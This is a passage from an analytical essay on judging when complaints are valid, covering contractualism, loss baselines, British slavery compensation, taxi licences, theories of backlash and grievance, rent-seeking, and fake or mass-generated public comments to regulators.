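Suikkanen's first example is a health policy that forces a few people, chosen at random, to undergo painful and dangerous experiments for the benefit of everyone else. Suppose each person has a 0.999 chance of a benefit worth 100 and a 0.001 chance of a harm worth −1,000. The policy's expected value for each person is 99.9 − 1 = 98.9, so on the *ex ante* view perhaps nobody has much of an objection. On the *ex post* view, the people experimented on have a very strong objection, which seems right.

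The other example supports the *ex ante* view instead. A virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of two vaccines. The first saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 0.999 chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.001 chance of dying, so about a thousand will die. On the *ex post* view, a child who dies has a stronger objection than any child with a paralysed leg, so doctors should choose the first vaccine. Most parents would surely choose the second for their own child, as the *ex ante* view recommends.

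Suikkanen regards the debate as open, but one difference between the examples may help. The researchers in the health policy seize people and hurt them, while the children who die from the virus were going to die without a vaccine. Someone deliberately used for other people's benefit under a rule seems to have a complaint even if the rule was a good bet for them at the time. It is much less clear that someone has a complaint if a rule merely failed to protect them.

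### Several rules, or none

Adams (2001) suspects that the test may leave us with no rules. He argues that judging any action involves a complete set of moral principles, because there are so many kinds of reasons for making exceptions to a principle. If two complete sets are reasonable, and adopting one means rejecting the other, it seems that people could reasonably reject either. Scanlon's early work suggests a partial answer. A society may need a rule about promises, for example, even though several rules would work equally well. Once people have settled on one of them, nobody can reasonably insist on ignoring it. The same would be true if the council had to choose between two equally good ramp designs.

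Disputes with very high stakes are harder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Thomas Nagel's view that, in the world as it is, there may be no principle of aid that everyone must accept. Any principle would either require too much of the affluent, from their point of view, or do too little for the destitute, from theirs.

The comparison that requires Gus to pay for a ramp could also require him to give up much more. Scanlon defends a principle that we must prevent something very bad from happening to someone if we can do so with only a slight or moderate sacrifice. According to the encyclopedia, similar reasoning may also require great sacrifices, such as giving away most of our income. In a case from Parfit, someone would gain more years of life from one of my organs than I would lose by giving it up. If the person with the greater burden always wins, I must give up the organ.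 Few people believe that, and Scanlon takes this as a sign that the comparison must either be more complicated or presuppose some rights. I could object that such a rule disrespects me by leaving no room for my own life. But a starving person could object that a rule letting me ignore her disrespects her, and contractualists have yet to agree on how to distinguish these two complaints.

### Complaints that only this test can decide

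The reasonable rejection test is most useful when each side consistently applies a general rule but their burdens are very unequal, as with Farah and Gus. The generalizability test would rule out an owner who wanted steps at his own door and ramps everywhere else, and a consistency test would rule out one who demanded a ramp after breaking his leg. But if Gus sincerely thinks that all customers must cope with buildings as they find them, and has always coped himself, his complaint passes both tests, as Farah's does. To choose between them, the council has to compare £1,500 with years of exclusion.

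Another example is the nurse who works through flu and complains that his colleagues don't. Under a rule that nurses must work through flu, a frail patient could catch it and die. Under a rule that allows sick leave, the worst any nurse faces is a few extra shifts each winter, perhaps three. The patient's objection is much stronger, so the nurse's complaint is invalid, although he is sincere, consistent and not self-interested. The complaint is invalid even if the patient never objected or knew that a nurse on the ward was ill.

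## Complaints about losing an advantage

Ben is right that he works more nights than he used to, and people who lose an advantage often describe the loss accurately, as he does. Whether anyone has wronged them depends on the baseline they measure the loss against.

### How a loss comes to feel like a wrong

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979 that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, often whatever they have now, and that a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. Ben has had his light rota for so long that it has become his reference point. But reference points come largely from habit, so being used to the light rota doesn't entitle Ben to it, just as a thief who gets used to a stolen watch isn't entitled to keep it.

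A loss also feels more like a wrong when there is someone to blame. In Felstiner and colleagues' sequence, an injury becomes a grievance only once the injured person holds somebody responsible. If Ben worked more nights because more patients came in, he would probably grumble about his luck. With a reform, he can blame the new manager, who decided on it, and Ana, who gained from it.

People who overrate themselves may think they have been wronged even when they have lost nothing. *Overconfidence and Prejudice* (2019) presents a mathematical model of a person who gets less recognition than he thinks he deserves. He can attribute the shortfall to discrimination against his own group or in favour of groups he competes with. The model predicts that he will overestimate discrimination against any group he belongs to and underestimate discrimination against his competitors.

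The same bias affects people who really do face discrimination. Suppose Ivan and Joy both do work worth £35,000 a year and both think it is worth £40,000. Ivan earns £35,000 and wrongly concludes that discrimination costs him £5,000. Joy earns £32,000 because her employer underpays women. She thinks this costs her £8,000, but it costs her £3,000. Both overestimate their loss by £5,000, but Joy's employer still owes her £3,000.

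Losing an advantage may do serious harm. *Political Power and Mortality* (2025) reports that death rates rose among some white groups after the US Voting Rights Act of 1965 strengthened the political power of non-white citizens. White households also lost ground materially relative to non-white ones. The paper suggests that the cause may be status threat, a majority's perception that a minority's rise endangers its position. The evidence is indirect, because the paper argues against several other explanations and then shows that the remaining pattern fits this one. If this is right, the people affected needed help. But the Act did not wrong white voters, because they never had a right to an electorate that excluded non-white citizens.

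### Three baselines

An inquirer can measure a loss against what people had before, what the law gave them, or what they were entitled to all along, meaning what they would have had under fair rules. These three baselines can give very different answers. The table compares Ben with two of the historical cases mentioned earlier, and assumes that he had his light rota for two years.

| | Measured from the status quo | Measured from the law | Measured from a fair starting point |
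|---|---|---|---|
| **Ben** | Works 2.7 more nights a month | No loss, if his contract lets the manager set the rota | No loss; he avoided about 65 nights in two years |
| **A planter** | Loses everyone he could have sold | Loses legal property | No loss; he owes years of wages |
| **A taxi-licence owner** | Loses most of the licence's value | No loss, if the licence never promised to keep rivals out | Disputed |

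The status quo is the easiest baseline to observe, and it has some moral weight because people take out mortgages and arrange childcare around it. But if it were always the right baseline, everyone who gained from an injustice would have a valid complaint against ending it.

The law determines what officials may do on a given day, but it can't settle a complaint about the law itself. A Jamaican planter legally owned his slaves on 31 July 1834 but not the next day, though slavery was already wrong while it was legal.

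A moral complaint alleges a wrong, so it has to use the third baseline, which is the one people argue about. Gibbard's ranchers disagreed about who owned the oil, so they also disagreed about whether sharing it would take anything from anyone. Ben's case is easier because a principle of equal nights is easy to defend.

### The planters' compensation

In August 1833 Parliament passed an Act to free more than 800,000 enslaved people in the British colonies. According to *The collection of slavery compensation, 1835–43* (Anson and Bennett, 2022), the government gave slave-owners £20 million. It borrowed £15 million from financiers led by Nathan Mayer Rothschild and Moses Montefiore and created the other £5 million as government stock. The freed people got no money, and their former owners also got up to six more years of their unpaid labour under a system called apprenticeship.

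The planters and their allies had three main arguments. They said slaves were lawful property, which the state could not take without paying. They also said, correctly, that Parliament had encouraged them to invest. In 1732 it had let creditors seize slaves to settle colonial debts, and in 1750 it had declared the trade to Africa "very advantageous to Great Britain". Finally, they said the whole country had profited from slavery, so the planters should not bear the whole cost of ending it.

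The commissioners made more than 40,000 awards, according to Wikiwand's *Slave Compensation Act 1837*. Wikipedia's *Centre for the Study of the Legacies of British Slave-ownership* says that most recipients had owned only one person or a few, while a small number of families received very large sums. Quartz reports that John Gladstone, a future prime minister's father who had argued for compensation, received more than £93,526 for 2,039 enslaved people. By contrast, BBC's *How did slave owners shape Britain?* quotes a widow who wrote, "I am much in want of money."

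Much of the money passed through agents in London, who charged commission. Anson and Bennett transcribed an account of £3.4 million for owners in Mauritius, the Cape of Good Hope and the Virgin Islands. Of this, £2.2 million went to ten account names.

Parliament had told the commissioners to take account of average sale prices in each colony, so an owner received more for someone he could have sold for more, regardless of how many years that person had worked without pay. The commissioners allotted about £2.11 million to Mauritius for 68,613 people and £1.73 million to Barbados for 82,807, or about £31 and £21 per person.

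The full title of the Slavery Abolition Act 1833 promised compensation to "the Persons hitherto entitled to the Services of such Slaves", which assumed that owners' losses should be measured from what they had under slavery. The planters could appeal to a general rule that the state must compensate people when it takes away what the law has allowed them to have. But the law had also taken things from the enslaved, including their freedom and their wages. A planter who applied this rule to everyone would have had to support their claims too, which were much larger. To limit the rule to legal property, he would have had to explain why a person's own labour didn't count.

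The planter's consistency was also open to question. In 1816 a British fleet bombarded Algiers and forced its ruler, the dey, to free more than a thousand Christian slaves and return ransom money he had recently received for others. The dey had held these people under the law of Algiers, just as planters held people under colonial law. A planter who approved of the bombardment would have needed to explain why he should be compensated when the dey was made to return money.

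Comparing objections person by person gives the same result. The widow's strongest objection to uncompensated abolition was that it would leave her poor. That is a weighty reason, but a poor widow who had never owned anyone had the same reason for help and got nothing. Payments based on need would have gone first to the freed people.

Parliament may still have been right to pay. Anson and Bennett call the money part of a compromise that helped to secure abolition. A family may likewise be right to pay a ransom if nothing else will bring a captive home, but that doesn't show that the kidnapper was owed anything. It is easy to confuse a justified payment with one that was owed. *Reparations*, a student history project, quotes the MP Edward Baines asking whether the government would withhold the remaining money from owners who had been cruel. Withholding it only from them would let kinder owners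 keep theirs.

In February 2018 the Treasury tweeted that Britain had used the £20 million "to buy freedom for all slaves in the Empire". It later deleted the tweet, but the University of Gloucestershire's *Legacies of slave ownership in Gloucestershire* quotes it. The wording makes freedom sound like something the owners had a right to sell. In *British Treasury's Tweet Shows Slavery Still Misunderstood*, the historian David Olusoga found it hard to imagine why anyone at the Treasury had thought slavery was a good subject for a "surprising #FridayFact".

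### Expectations the state encouraged

The planters' second argument deserves a separate answer, because people can have a valid complaint when a government leads them to rely on something and then takes it away. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls argues that people who do what just institutions say they will reward have "legitimate expectations" and are entitled to the reward. This gives the planters little help, since the institution they relied on, slavery, was unjust.

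Suppose someone buys a bicycle from a shop and it turns out to be stolen. The owner should get it back, and the buyer can ask the shop for a refund but has no claim on the owner. Similarly, if Britain owed the planters anything for encouraging them, the debt was Britain's alone, yet apprenticeship made the freed people cover part of it with their labour. The planters' claim on Britain was also weaker than the buyer's claim on the shop, because the planters knew they were buying human beings. And a refund covers only what the buyer paid, whereas a planter could also claim for the children of people he had owned, for whom he had paid nothing.

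The claim is much stronger when a government promises something it has a right to give. In 1993 an English health authority moved Pamela Coughlan, who was severely disabled, into a home called Mardon House and promised that she and the other residents could stay for as long as they chose. Five years later it decided to close the home. The Court of Appeal ruled in 1999 that the authority could not fairly break its promise without an overriding public interest, and that it had not shown one.

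Taxi licences fall between these cases. New York City sold licences, called medallions, at auction and advertised them as a good investment. The price passed $1 million in 2014, then collapsed under competition from ride-hailing companies and the effects of years of reckless lending to buyers. The city was entitled to license taxis, but limiting their number kept other drivers out of work and raised fares for passengers, who had never agreed to protect the price of a medallion.

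Suppose a driver bought a taxi medallion from the city for $900,000 in 2013, mostly with borrowed money, and an investor bought one for $50,000 in the 1980s and has rented it out ever since. Each medallion is now worth $200,000. Both owners have lost $800,000 from the peak price of $1 million, but compared with what they paid, the driver has lost $700,000 and the investor has gained $150,000. The driver has a good complaint that the city sold him the medallion on a misleading promise. The investor's complaint is much weaker. The driver's complaint supports only a claim for money from the city, since ride-hailing passengers did not mislead him.

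### Theories of backlash

Calling resistance "backlash" often implies that the people resisting had no right to what they are defending. Scholars disagree about whether the word should imply this, and they look for different kinds of evidence.

*Queering Gender Backlash* quotes Seymour Martin Lipset and Earl Raab's definition of backlash as coming from groups "declining in a felt sense of importance, influence, and power". The journalist Susan Faludi drew on this definition in *Backlash* (1991), her book about resistance to women's progress in America. But a sense of decline is poor evidence of whether a complaint is valid, because people can lose influence justly or unjustly. Workers whose employer has broken their union, for example, would also fit the definition.

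In *Toward a Theory of Backlash*, Mansbridge and Shames (2008) seek a non-ideological definition of backlash. They begin with a challenge to the status quo and suggest using the word only for resistance that involves coercive power. On this definition, a man who writes an article against quotas for women is not engaged in backlash, but an employer who sacks the women campaigning for them may be. The definition deliberately leaves open whether the status quo was fair.

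The philosopher Ann Cudd puts fairness first. She defines oppression as "the existence of unequal and unjust institutional constraints", which harm one group and benefit another, according to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Analyzing Oppression*. By that definition, an inquirer can find evidence that someone's advantage is unearned by examining the institution, without studying the person's feelings. Cudd also co-edited *Theorizing Backlash* (2002), which concludes that resentment of feminism in universities amounts to "a backlash against progress". To use "backlash" in this sense, an inquirer must already know that the change is progress, which may be the point in dispute.

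In *Angry White Men* (2013), the sociologist Michael Kimmel describes "aggrieved entitlement", the sense that someone has snatched away benefits one had a right to expect. He recalls a talk show titled "A Black Woman Stole My Job", on which white men complained of discrimination. Kimmel asked about the word "my" and why the men thought the job was theirs. His question exposes their assumption that they were entitled to it. However, someone whom an employer illegally passed over might also say "my job", and would be right, so an inquirer still has to check whether the speaker had a right to the job.

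In *Down Girl* (2017), the philosopher Kate Manne describes men who expect attention and care from women and treat a refusal as an offence. She compares them to a restaurant customer whose waitress ignores him, or expects him to wait on her. The customer may be just as indignant, but he has a better case because he ordered a meal. So indignation at a refusal is evidence that someone feels entitled, but we still have to ask whether anyone owes them anything.

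Some resistance may have little to do with advantage. *Perpetuating the patriarchy* (2019), a reply to Manne, attributes one form of backlash to "meaning vertigo", a kind of social anxiety. Resistance also doesn't always follow a loss. Paternotte (2020) found that campaigns against "gender" in Bulgaria and Romania both reached full speed in 2018, although the Bulgarian campaign targeted a convention on violence against women and the Romanian one targeted the constitutional definition of marriage. He says that campaigners in several countries act to prevent claims that nobody has made yet. They may have a valid complaint about a future wrong, but they can't support it by pointing to something they have lost.

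### Wallace on the politics of grievance

Theories of backlash mostly concern what people stand to lose. Wallace (2024), in *The Politics of Grievance and Other Pathologies of Influence*, a draft chapter of a planned book, focuses more on what their anger is about. As in his work on hypocrisy, he treats blame as a response to someone breaking a moral demand. When blame works well, the injured person tells the wrongdoer about the wrong, and the wrongdoer can acknowledge it, apologise and make amends. Blame goes wrong when something about it rules out that kind of exchange.

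Wallace begins with a boss who yells at his staff and throws plates at the wall over trouble he caused. His staff can't repair anything, because they did nothing wrong. Political anger puzzles Wallace more, because many people seem to enjoy it and seek it out. He thinks it must meet some need.

Wallace's explanation borrows from Friedrich Nietzsche's *On the Genealogy of Morals* (1887). Nietzsche imagined that the powerless in ancient aristocratic societies hated the nobles. But the nobles were admirable by the values of the time, so the hatred made no sense even to the people who felt it. Wallace calls this an "intelligibility deficit". The powerless then accepted new values, under which the nobles' pride and self-assertion were vices, and this made the hatred seem deserved.

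Wallace suspects that something similar happens today. People define their own group partly by its opponents, so they feel hostile before the other side has done anything. Then they hear a story in which the other side has wronged them, which gives them something to be hostile about. In his view, populist politicians and social media mostly create resentment this way, rather than simply tapping resentment people already have.

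These stories often start from something true. Hillary Clinton put some of Donald Trump's supporters in a "basket of deplorables", but many people came to believe that she despised all Republicans. Wallace doubts that an apology would help in such cases, because people would soon attach new complaints to it.

He concedes that many of the same communities have suffered genuine wrongs, including an opioid crisis that he says the pharmaceutical industry engineered for profit. The most constructive response he can think of is to address those wrongs and treat them as what the anger is really about. He admits this is "somewhat patronizing", since it doesn't take people's own complaints at face value, and he doubts it would calm them.

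### Checking Wallace's diagnosis

Wallace offers a standard for good blame and a diagnosis of bad blame, and we could accept either without the other. The standard works well on simple cases. A slaveholder could free people and pay them what he owed, but Ben's new manager has nothing to put right. However, an accused person sometimes makes amends for a wrong that never happened. Parliament described the planters as people "hitherto entitled" and paid them £20 million, but the payment did not make their complaint valid. So we have to decide whether there was a wrong before applying the standard.

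The standard is also harder to apply when no single person is responsible. Wallace discusses rural Americans who feel that others have cut in line ahead of them. He finds their stories hard to engage with because the stories are abstract and somewhat detached from specific incidents. But a complaint that banks refused loans to Black families for decades can sound just as abstract until someone examines the loan records.

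The diagnosis is much harder to check. When an outsider meets an angry man with an exaggerated story about his opponents, the man may have hated them first, and the story made sense of his hatred. Or one of them may have wronged him, and he then came to hate them all and exaggerate what they had done. In *The Politics of Resentment*, Engels (2015) takes a view closer to the second, arguing that elites hijack popular resentment that is already justified.

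Researchers could follow the same people for years to see whether hostility comes before any belief in a wrong. But Wallace says in a note that his account predicts some tendency to experience serious hostility in terms of vague imagined wrongs from the start, so finding such beliefs at the beginning would not refute him. *The Anti-Social Triad of Grievance Politics* (Capelos et al., 2024) describes a reactionary outlook, a complex emotion called *ressentiment* and a form of collective narcissism that continually affect one another, which makes the order of events even harder to establish.

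A better test might be whether people become less angry once a genuine wrong is put right, as Engels's view implies, or find something new to be angry about, as Wallace's does. Wallace mentions a rally in Michigan where the crowd went along with Trump's claim to have brought car plants to the state, which Wallace calls a delusional fantasy. One rally is thin evidence, and he says that assembling the historical and psychological evidence is a job for others.

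Another approach is to look for signs in what people say. Capelos, Salmela and Krisciunaite, in *Grievance Politics* (2022), studied seemingly angry passages from books including Kimmel's and one by Faludi. Where they might have expected ordinary anger, they found signs of *ressentiment*, including envy, a sense of victimhood, powerlessness and a preference for inaction. But we would also expect people who have been wronged and have no remedy to feel powerless and not to act. Many of the shipyard workers with asbestosis never complained to anyone.

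Attributing a complaint to resentment is convenient for anyone who would rather not answer it. A council leader who decides that residents are merely hostile sees no reason to read their letters. The choice of words can also prejudge a complaint. Patheos describes a dispute among political scientists over whether rural Americans feel "resentment" or "rage", and Rostbøll (2023) complains that writers on populism often leave it unclear what resentment is. Wallace is aware of the danger of dismissing complaints this way and, elsewhere in his chapter, criticises people who discount the anger of the oppressed. A sensible rule is to examine a complaint's merits first and consider the complainant's psychology only if the complaint fails, as the US Supreme Court did with sham lawsuits.

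An inquirer should also apply the diagnosis to both political sides. Most of Wallace's examples come from the American right, but he includes San Francisco progressives who call supporters of new housing shills for developers, even when the plan is low-income homes on a department store's valet parking lot. Feminists have faced a similar charge. First Things' *Jean Bethke Elshtain on Paranoid Feminists* (2012) recommends a 1992 review in which Elshtain, a political theorist, mocked Faludi's "backlash" as a "living, breathing monster" with irresistible force.

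Elshtain may have a point about the sweeping version of Faludi's thesis, but the book also makes claims that anyone can check. Faludi disputed *Newsweek*'s famous claim that a single woman of 40 was more likely to be killed by a terrorist than to marry, and the magazine eventually retracted it. Similarly, a court can investigate a voter's claim that a drug company misled local doctors about opioids much more easily than a claim that coastal elites want his town to die.

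Men's complaints about feminism vary in the same way. In *Lessons in Disaster*, the feminist writer Jill Filipovic concedes that progressives have at times embraced mockery, such as mugs that said "Male Tears". A man who objects to a colleague's mug has a small complaint, and she can acknowledge it and put the mug away. Filipovic thinks he would be wrong to say that feminists enjoy seeing men suffer, and his colleague couldn't apologise for that on their behalf.

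## Complaints made for gain or manufactured in bulk

Unlike Ben, who complained about a loss, the certified nurses who wanted their hospital to bar everyone else from well-paid overtime had lost nothing and were using a complaint to get something. Some complaints are submitted by someone else under borrowed or invented names. Economists have studied complaints made for gain since the 1960s. Officials learned about forged complaints more recently, when they received millions of them.

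### The cost of rent-seeking

The economist Gordon Tullock began the modern study of rent-seeking with a 1967 article that compared tariffs and monopolies to theft. When a burglar takes £100, the money only changes hands, but burglars also buy tools and watch houses, householders buy locks, and taxpayers pay for police. All that money and effort could have gone into making something. Tullock argued that a protected market has the same hidden cost, because firms spend money to get the protection and others spend money to stop them.

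Anne Krueger named the practice "rent-seeking" in 1974. She studied governments that rationed imports by licence, which let licence holders sell scarce goods at a large mark-up. Where officials allocated licences by factory size, firms had a reason to build bigger factories than they could use. Krueger estimated that import licences in Turkey were worth about 15 per cent of the country's national product in 1968.

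In a later model of Tullock's, several contenders compete for one prize, and each has a chance of winning equal to its share of the total spending. If *n* firms compete for a prize worth *V*, each does best by spending *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*². If ten taxi firms compete for the only rank at an airport, and it is worth £100,000, each spends £9,000, for a total of £90,000. Some of that money may go on letters complaining about a rival's brakes. The brakes may also be dangerous, and the airport can find out by having a mechanic inspect them.

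The economists' definition of rent-seeking also covers Ana, who puts effort into changing a rule in her favour and produces nothing by it, and the petitioners who asked Massachusetts for their freedom. Few people would call them rent-seekers, but only because they were owed what they asked for. The label therefore depends on a baseline of what people are owed, as a complaint about a loss does, so an inquirer can't use it to find out who is owed what.

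### Why some groups complain more than others

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why small groups with a lot at stake often get their way against much larger ones. Suppose a region's 50 opticians ask for a rule that only opticians may sell reading glasses. The rule would bring each of them £20,000 a year, or £1 million in all, and cost 200,000 customers £8 a year each, or £1.6 million in all. The opticians can meet in one room, and they would notice if one of them didn't pay his share of the campaign. A customer who spent an evening writing to the council would give up more than £8 worth of her time, and she would get the cheaper glasses anyway if other people wrote instead, so the council hears mainly from the opticians.

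Olson thought that large groups usually organise only if they can make people join or offer members something extra, such as cheap insurance. His theory is worse at explaining campaigns that people join out of conviction. Hundreds of thousands of people in Britain, for example, signed petitions against the slave trade, though the trade did not harm them.

The theory predicts who will complain, not whether they are right. Farah and the town's few other wheelchair users also have a lot at stake, while a rule requiring ramps would cost each café customer a fraction of a penny. If they organised and their opponents didn't, their complaint would still be valid. Olson's theory does give an inquirer a reason to look for people who would lose a little and haven't written in. The council could estimate the customers' £1.6 million without receiving any letters about it.

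### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983 Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked for American regulators, described how people with moral motives and people with commercial ones can support the same rule. His example was the ban on selling alcohol on Sundays in parts of the United States. Baptists supported it because they thought people shouldn't drink on the Sabbath. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because the ban closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a reason they could state in public, which the bootleggers could not do.

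Yandle saw the same pattern in American air pollution law. Environmentalists wanted power stations to emit less sulphur. Mining companies and unions in the eastern states, where much of the coal is high in sulphur, wanted protection from cleaner western coal. After Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977, regulators required new power stations to remove a percentage of the sulphur from their emissions even if they burned low-sulphur coal, which took away much of the advantage of buying it. A plain limit on emissions would have let power stations choose the cheapest way to cut sulphur.

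An inquirer can therefore look for another rule that would give the Baptists what they want and the bootleggers nothing. If one exists, the moral case doesn't support the rule the bootleggers prefer. The certified nurses' demand failed this test.

The fact that bootleggers profit from a ban on Sunday sales doesn't weaken the Baptists' argument against Sunday drinking, though. Opponents of a rule often treat a company's support for it as if it settled the matter, which repeats the mistake of judging a complaint by its motive. It makes more sense to discount the company's support and then ask whether the argument persuades people who have nothing to gain.

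### The taxi owners' mixed complaint

When Uber and similar companies arrived, taxi-licence owners were both the bootleggers and the Baptists, because they wanted to protect their income and also said that unlicensed competition was unsafe and unfair. A limit on the number of taxis creates rent by letting owners charge more, but Tullock had used New York's taxis in 1975 to show that a licence's current holder may not be the person who got that rent.

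Suppose a limit on taxis raises an owner's income by $30,000 a year. If investors expect a return of 5 per cent, a licence will sell for about $600,000, because 5 per cent of $600,000 is $30,000. A driver who borrows that sum pays the extra $30,000 in interest and earns no more than he would without the limit. The gain went to whoever held the licence when the limit began to raise incomes, or to the city if it sold the licence at auction. Yet if the city abolishes the limit, the driver loses $600,000. Tullock called this the transitional gains trap. The current owners profit very little from the rule but would lose heavily without it, so they fight for it as hard as they would if it were making them rich.

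The owners' claim that ride-hailing hurt their incomes was largely true. Berger, Chen and Frey (2018), in *Drivers of Disruption?*, compared American cities before and after Uber's arrival and found that employed taxi drivers' earnings fell by about 10 per cent relative to those in cities without it. But, as with Ben, a loss alone doesn't show that anyone did wrong.

The taxi owners also said that cities had broken a promise and treated similar cases differently. Chicago's owners took both claims to a federal appeals court, which rejected them in *Illinois Transportation Trade Association v. City of Chicago* (2016). Judge Richard Posner compared a taxi licence to a licence for a coffee shop, which doesn't entitle its owner to stop someone opening a tea shop. A taxi licence gave its holder the right to run a taxi in Chicago but no right to be free of competition.

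Posner judged the claim of unequal treatment by looking for relevant differences, much as in the consistency test. People who hail taxis in the street know nothing about the driver, whereas ride-hailing passengers sign up first and the company tells them who is coming and what the fare will be. That is a good reason to regulate fares differently, but a poor reason to require wheelchair-accessible vehicles from only one of the two, since a wheelchair user needs a ramp however she books. American courts only require a rational basis for a distinction like this, so a taxi owner could lose in court and still have a valid complaint. The city could resolve the complaint by relaxing the rules for taxis, without restricting anyone else.

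The remaining complaint came from drivers who had bought their licences on a city's misleading promise. In 2021, after indebted drivers went on hunger strike, New York agreed to guarantee loans that the main lender had cut to $170,000, which helped the owners who had borrowed most.

### How much a complaint tells an inquirer

Investigators often have to decide which complaints to look into before they know the facts. A complaint is evidence that something is wrong only if people are more likely to complain when something is wrong than when nothing is.

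In a hypothetical hospital, 30 per cent of changes to working practices are wrong. The consultants (group A), whose staff association has a full-time press officer, complain about 90 per cent of the wrong changes and 60 per cent of the others. The night cleaners (group B), whose agency can drop them without notice, complain about 20 per cent of the wrong changes and 2 per cent of the others.

Out of 1,000 changes, 300 are wrong. The consultants complain about 270 of these and 420 of the other 700, so 270 of their 690 complaints, or 39 per cent, are about a wrong change. The cleaners complain about 60 of the 300 wrong changes and 14 of the others, so 60 of their 74 complaints, or 81 per cent, are about a wrong change. The same arithmetic gives the share of changes that are wrong when a group does not complain.

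| | Group A, consultants | Group B, cleaners |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that a change is wrong, before anyone speaks | 30% | 30% |
| After the group complains | 39% | **81%** |
| After the group stays silent | 10% | **26%** |

The cleaners' complaint is stronger evidence because they are ten times as likely to complain about a wrong change as about a harmless one (20 per cent against 2 per cent), while the consultants are only one and a half times as likely. But the hospital can learn almost nothing from the cleaners' silence. They say nothing about 240 of the 300 wrong changes, so a manager who takes their silence as approval will make many mistakes.

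The hospital still has reason not to keep the cleaners frightened, even if fear makes their complaints more informative. Suppose it lets them complain anonymously, and they then complain about 70 per cent of wrong changes and 20 per cent of the others. A single complaint would raise the probability that a change was wrong to only 60 per cent, but the hospital would hear about 210 of the 300 wrong changes instead of 60. Silence would also become useful evidence, since it would lower the probability to 14 per cent.

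In practice, the inquirer does not know these percentages. A manager who dislikes the consultants may assume that they complain about everything and so give their complaints no weight. He could check this by counting how often they kept quiet about past changes. The example also concerns only the decision whether to investigate a change. Once someone has examined the change and found it wrong, it no longer matters who complained.

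### False names and mass emails

In the figures above, complaints are assumed to come from the people named on them. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecoms, invited comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the requirement that internet providers treat all traffic alike. It received 22 million comments, around 18 million of which later turned out to be fake, according to QOSHE's *Does the public comment system have an AI problem* (2026), which reposts an article from Fast Company.

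Most of what we know about the public comments on repealing net neutrality comes from *Fake Comments*, a 2021 report by the office of New York's attorney general, Letitia James. It traced more than 8.5 million comments to a pro-repeal campaign funded by the broadband industry. The campaign hired companies that collect people's details by offering them things like gift cards, and these companies submitted comments in the names of millions of people who had never agreed to it. A single teenage college student submitted another 7.7 million comments in favour of net neutrality under made-up names. Both efforts took place a few years before AI writing tools appeared. The comment totals mostly reflected the industry's spending and one student's efforts, so they were not a reliable measure of public opinion.

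The Southern Californian case is less clear. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, the region's air regulator, voted on rules that would have added fees starting at $100 to new gas furnaces and $50 to new gas water heaters. The regulator expected the rules to prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths. An agenda item usually draws only a few comments, according to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation. This one drew more than 20,000 emails in opposition, and the board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5.

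Matt Klink, a consultant, took credit for the emails. He is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the owner of the Southern California Gas Company, and he ran the campaign through CiviClick, a platform that advertises itself as AI-powered. The Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers crack down on AI used in public comment* (2026) reports that CiviClick says it did not use AI in this campaign, but that its chief executive would not say how the company generated the emails.

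The regulator's staff contacted 172 of the people named as senders and asked whether they had written. Of the five who replied, two said they had and three said they knew nothing about it. A campaigner from the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, reached another four people, who all said they hadn't written.

Five replies, three of them indicating a false name, are too few to estimate the share of false names reliably. Even if the five were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. They weren't a random sample, because 167 people didn't answer. Someone who discovers a forged letter in her name has more reason to reply than someone who wrote one and forgot about it. But a person who has never heard of the campaign may delete the regulator's message as spam. The regulator said it couldn't draw a definitive conclusion,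 which seems right about the share, though it is much harder to doubt that some of the names were false.

No one can say how many votes the emails changed. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the decision. But the US attorney for the area had also threatened to sue, and Klink says almost 40 local governments opposed the rules. About 250 people joined the meeting, and many of the opponents worried about the cost of upgrading their homes. Even without the emails, the board could have compared that cost with the early deaths and asthma cases the rules would prevent.

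### Washington State's sign-ins

In February 2026 Washington State's legislature considered a 9.9 per cent tax on income above $1 million. Residents can sign in for or against a bill on the legislature's website without testifying, and there were more than 100,000 sign-ins against this one by the eve of a House committee hearing. Victoria Hunt, a state senator sponsoring the bill, said that someone had used her name to sign in against it. According to The Spokesman-Review's *State senator, former congressman among those who allege fraudulent opposition* (2026), the form asks for a name and address but does not appear to check them.

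Invest in Washington Now, a group that supported the tax, said it had confirmed more than 100 impersonations. It also counted 15,573 duplicate sign-ins for the Senate hearing and 22,251 for the House hearing. Techdirt's *37,000 Fake AI Comments Mysteriously Oppose Washington State's Effort* (2026) adds the duplicates together in its headline, but a duplicate name shows neither that the comment was fake nor that AI wrote it. Two people can share a name, and someone who is unsure whether the form worked may submit it twice. GeekWire's *Group alleges fake sign-ins used to pad apparent opposition* reports that the group's evidence of automation was that many duplicates arrived within seconds of each other. A simple script could produce that pattern without AI.

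The legislature's own estimate was vaguer. In the Washington State House Democrats' *Finance Chair April Berg on Public Comment Manipulation on the Millionaire's Tax* (2026), Berg said an initial investigation had found "potentially tens of thousands" of fraudulent or duplicate entries. Her party proposed the tax, but the House's chief clerk was also investigating, and nobody seems to deny that some of the names were stolen.

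The tax's supporters had checked only their opponents' sign-ins. Unmitigated Risk's *The Data Doesn't Support the Narrative* (2026), a post on a personal blog about computer security, applied the same tests to both sides. It found about 2,800 names against the tax that appeared only in the middle of the night, and 934 sign-ins for the tax in one five-hour stretch before dawn, with no name repeated. A group of that size drawn from the tax's known supporters would normally include about 60 repeats, so the lack of any suggests that somebody was working from a list. Removing the night-time names from both sides left roughly 90,000 opponents and 9,100 supporters.

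The post was written quickly and, by its author's account, may contain mistakes in its method. It could not check identities, so it would have missed a forger who used each stolen name once, in the daytime. Still, the analysis gives good reason for caution about accusations of fakery, because both sides had suspicious entries and removing them barely changed the ratio. A legislator who dismissed all the opposition because some of it was forged would have ignored tens of thousands of people who, as far as anyone knows, had simply signed in.

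### When every letter is different

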